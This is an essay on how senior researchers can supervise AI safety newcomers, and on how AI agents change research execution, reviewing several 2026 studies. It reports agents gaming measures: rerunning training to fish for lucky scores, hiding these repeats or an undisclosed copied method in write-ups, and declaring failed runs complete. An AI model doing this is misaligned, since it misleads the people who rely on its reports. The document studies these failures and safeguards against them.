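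Group meetings save a senior researcher the most time. One MATS mentor meets each fellow individually for an hour every week and adds a two-hour meeting for the whole group. A senior researcher with 20 hours a week could do this for two groups of eight, using 16 hours for individual meetings and four for group meetings. Each newcomer would still get three hours of contact a week, but the senior researcher could direct 16 people instead of seven. Newcomers would also hear the reasoning behind decisions on seven other projects, which might help them develop their own taste.

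The drawback of a group meeting is that most of it concerns somebody else's work. Group meetings will help more if the projects are similar, although similar projects also tend to fail together. Fellows' reactions to another kind of group meeting suggest that not every discussion is useful. In winter 2023–24, MATS ran weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, mostly led by former fellows and other members of the AI safety community. The median fellow attended four of the seven, and 57% would have preferred fewer. The discussions covered broad topics such as how hard alignment is, and fellows with ten weeks to finish a project may have had more pressing questions.

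## What changes when AI systems do the execution

The supervision estimates so far assume that newcomers write the code and run the experiments themselves. AI agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks unaided, now do much of this work. If they can do all of it, a newcomer's execution skill matters little and research taste becomes the scarce ability, as Africa has argued for alignment research. The argument fails if agents still need skilled help with execution, or if they can supply the taste as well.

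### What employers expected

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that how they worked had completely changed within three years, and that they were starting to have agents build whole features. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

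The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In a reply to a reader, MATS added that the large companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly wanted those with extreme research taste.

These are employers' forecasts, and the observation about engineers only partly supports the argument. People who can't write good code will struggle to recognise bad code, so execution skill keeps some of its value when agents write the code. Experienced software engineers might benefit from agents more than bright graduates would.

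### Agents given somebody else's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving inputs that no longer resemble those it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and time on graphics processors (GPUs) for experiments.

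The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. But they tested these on small datasets, often artificial or picked by hand, treated the weak results as refutations, and moved to less interesting claims. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half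 of the model budget unspent.

AI reviewers read the drafts along the way and raised many of the same objections the authors later did, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

This result is evidence that borrowing a good question is not enough. The agents got their question from people who had spent months on it, but they still failed on decisions between strategy and tactics, such as whether a failed test should end a line of work. However, nobody was watching the runs with permission to intervene. A newcomer with modest taste might have identified the reviewers' most serious objection and told the agent to start again with better data.

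Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. When the team used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to repeat the question about tables, they saw nearly all the same failures. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses.

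### Agents looking for a method that already existed

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, a task with a clear score. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. For comparison, Owen and Bye used a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

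On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Adjusting for slower training reduces that to 15%, and Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The model may have been a poor choice for this test because, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. While working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, reports that in tests of ten models, 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. A newcomer who passes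 an agent's summary on to a senior researcher may therefore be reporting a failure as a success.

Newer models did somewhat better, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

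Some evidence counts against the premise that agents have taken over execution. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do everything their experiments required, but getting a delicate method to work may demand more than getting an experiment to run.

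### A target and 150 attempts

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026. The agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 shared a survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and got back a score. The agents could read one another's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

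On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 30%, 40% and 50% of the gap on three benchmarks would score (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 39%. A method that failed to improve one of them would score zero, however well it did on the others. An automatic check also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

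The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

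Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. This is the most direct evidence that agents may not need a person's taste, at least for choosing a method once the problem and the benchmarks are fixed. Two facts weaken this evidence. The agents could drop the researcher's idea after a fair try, and the agents in both groups had read the same survey.

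Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the researchers is also lopsided. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. If none of the 150 methods had any effect, random error alone would make the best one appear to improve results by about 2.6 standard errors. But the gains on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' results were not due to luck alone.

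Many attempts can make up for poor judgment about each one. If an idea works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a researcher's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's only 2%. The agent needs about 11 attempts to match the researcher's chance of success with one idea, and 150 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of running an agent's model at about $4 an hour. At those rates, five agents would cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding GPUs, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for the full eight hours.

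The models in Epoch AI's study also had a score to aim at, so a measurable target can't be enough on its own. Their task was harder, since they had to improve on a strong method with something new. Chen and colleagues chose small models with much room to improve, and the literature already contained useful remedies. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

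In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), this kind of search produced, within ten rounds, a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. But the models' ideas tended to stop improving early, and training a model to propose higher-scoring ideas made it converge on simple ones.

### When there is no good measure

Much of the human judgment in the Anthropic study went into choosing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. They also found that methods did not generalise when agents aimed at a single benchmark, so someone had to choose several that measured different aspects of the problem.

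The check on general abilities was careful, but it could miss a drop of around ten percentage points. The retrained models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but all the winning methods passed the check.

How much such gaps matter depends on how good the original ideas were. Suppose a test passes every good method but also some bad ones. The table uses the same invented success rates as before.

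| Bad methods that pass the test | Good methods among those that pass, agent's ideas (2% good) | Good methods among those that pass, researcher's ideas (20% good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 98% |
| 5% | 29% | 83% |
| 20% | 9% | 56% |

More attempts produce more good methods, but false successes increase at the same rate, so the share of apparent successes that are real stays the same. Trying many ideas can therefore replace taste only where the measure of success is very accurate. Where the measure is poor, the ability to tell in advance which ideas deserve a test matters a great deal.

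In much of alignment research, nobody knows how many bad methods would pass, because nobody can safely observe the outcome that matters. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They warn that agents would have no target to optimize for when a problem is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that agents could make far fewer attempts at problems that appear only after days of work.

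A model's judgment might serve as the measure where no benchmark exists. In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the benchmarks with audits in which models invent situations to provoke bad behaviour and grade the responses. Claude Sonnet 5 used these audits to find training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

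This suggests that search can work without a fixed benchmark when a grader can recognise the bad behaviour in a conversation. Judging whether a research finding is sound may be much harder. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers were poor, so the reviewer may have judged them correctly, or it may simply reject everything. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

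Agents also look for flaws in the measure. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, as Epoch AI also saw. None became a winning method, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Models that choose the experiments

Newer results suggest that models are acquiring some research taste, at least of the tactical kind. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separated taste from coding by having each model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

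Sherburn measures taste by how much compute a researcher needs to match an expert's score, so someone who needs half as much as the expert has twice the taste. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that estimate, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

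On this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would quadruple it during a six-month crisis. Measured by final scores instead, their taste doubles every 14.6 months and would grow by about a third in that time.

Sherburn's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that taste as a whole will remain scarce. But the models received the problem and could score their progress, so the result is little evidence of how well they choose problems, which is harder. In TASTE, few models predicted experienced researchers' preferences clearly better than chance.

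A smaller experiment in July 2026 tested whether models can predict which follow-up experiments a finding needs. It showed seven models only the main finding of each of four recent alignment papers. Each model proposed up to 64 experiments, and another model judged whether any of them matched the follow-up experiments in the papers.

The results varied more between papers than between models. For one paper, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings, while for another they recovered two of seven. The other five concerned a training technique that the main finding did not mention. The models proposed other sensible experiments for that paper, so a low score may mean only that they would have taken the research in a different direction. More capable models did not clearly recover more findings. On the most predictable paper, Fable 5 recovered an average of 4.2 findings and the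 older GPT-5.4 recovered an average of 6.5.

The experiment used only four papers and four runs per setting, too few to rank the models reliably. A reader also criticised its check for memorisation, which asked models whether they recognised each paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to recognise one that came out two months after the model's release. The experimenter agreed that the check was poor and asked the models to name each paper's authors instead. No model could name any author of the paper Haiku had appeared to recognise. For another paper, three models named four of the five authors, probably because the same people had written a well-known earlier paper. The reader doubted that any model had memorised the papers, and worried more about the small sample and whether the prompts had drawn out the models' full ability.

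Even if the models' 64 suggestions are good, somebody has to choose among them. At one experiment a day, running them all would take about 13 working weeks, half of a six-month crisis. Several agents could share the work, but somebody would still have to interpret 64 results.

### A newcomer with agents

When a project has a good measure of success, AI agents probably reduce how much direction a newcomer needs from senior researchers. A senior researcher could choose the problem, approve the benchmarks and leave the newcomer to run the search for a solution. On open-ended projects, agents may increase the need for direction, because experiments finish faster and the newcomer has to decide sooner what to do next.

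METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) roughly estimates how much a better model speeds people up. METR, which evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear score.

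Suppose newcomers on open-ended projects also became 1.8 times faster, and their need for supervision grew in proportion. The three hours a week that MATS fellows needed on average would become 5.4. A senior researcher with 20 hours a week could then supervise three or four newcomers instead of six or seven, and the group would complete no more research than before. If a model could answer half of the newcomers' questions well, each would need only 2.7 hours. The senior researcher could then supervise seven newcomers, who would complete nearly twice as much research as the original group.

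Models could plausibly answer some of those questions already. They can design experiments to improve a score, suggest controls and list objections to a draft. There is much weaker evidence that they can tell which objection is fatal, when to abandon a direction, or which of two proposals deserves six months of work. A senior researcher should probably keep those decisions. If newcomers relied on the same few models to make them, their mistakes would also become more alike, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents already explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

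Newcomers also find it hard to notice when a model's advice is wrong, much like the junior engineers who accepted poor code. Some safeguards need little of a senior researcher's time. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and had a separate model compare the description with the code. A crisis organisation could adopt both rules and also require newcomers to report how many runs an agent made and to repeat the best one before presenting it at a meeting.
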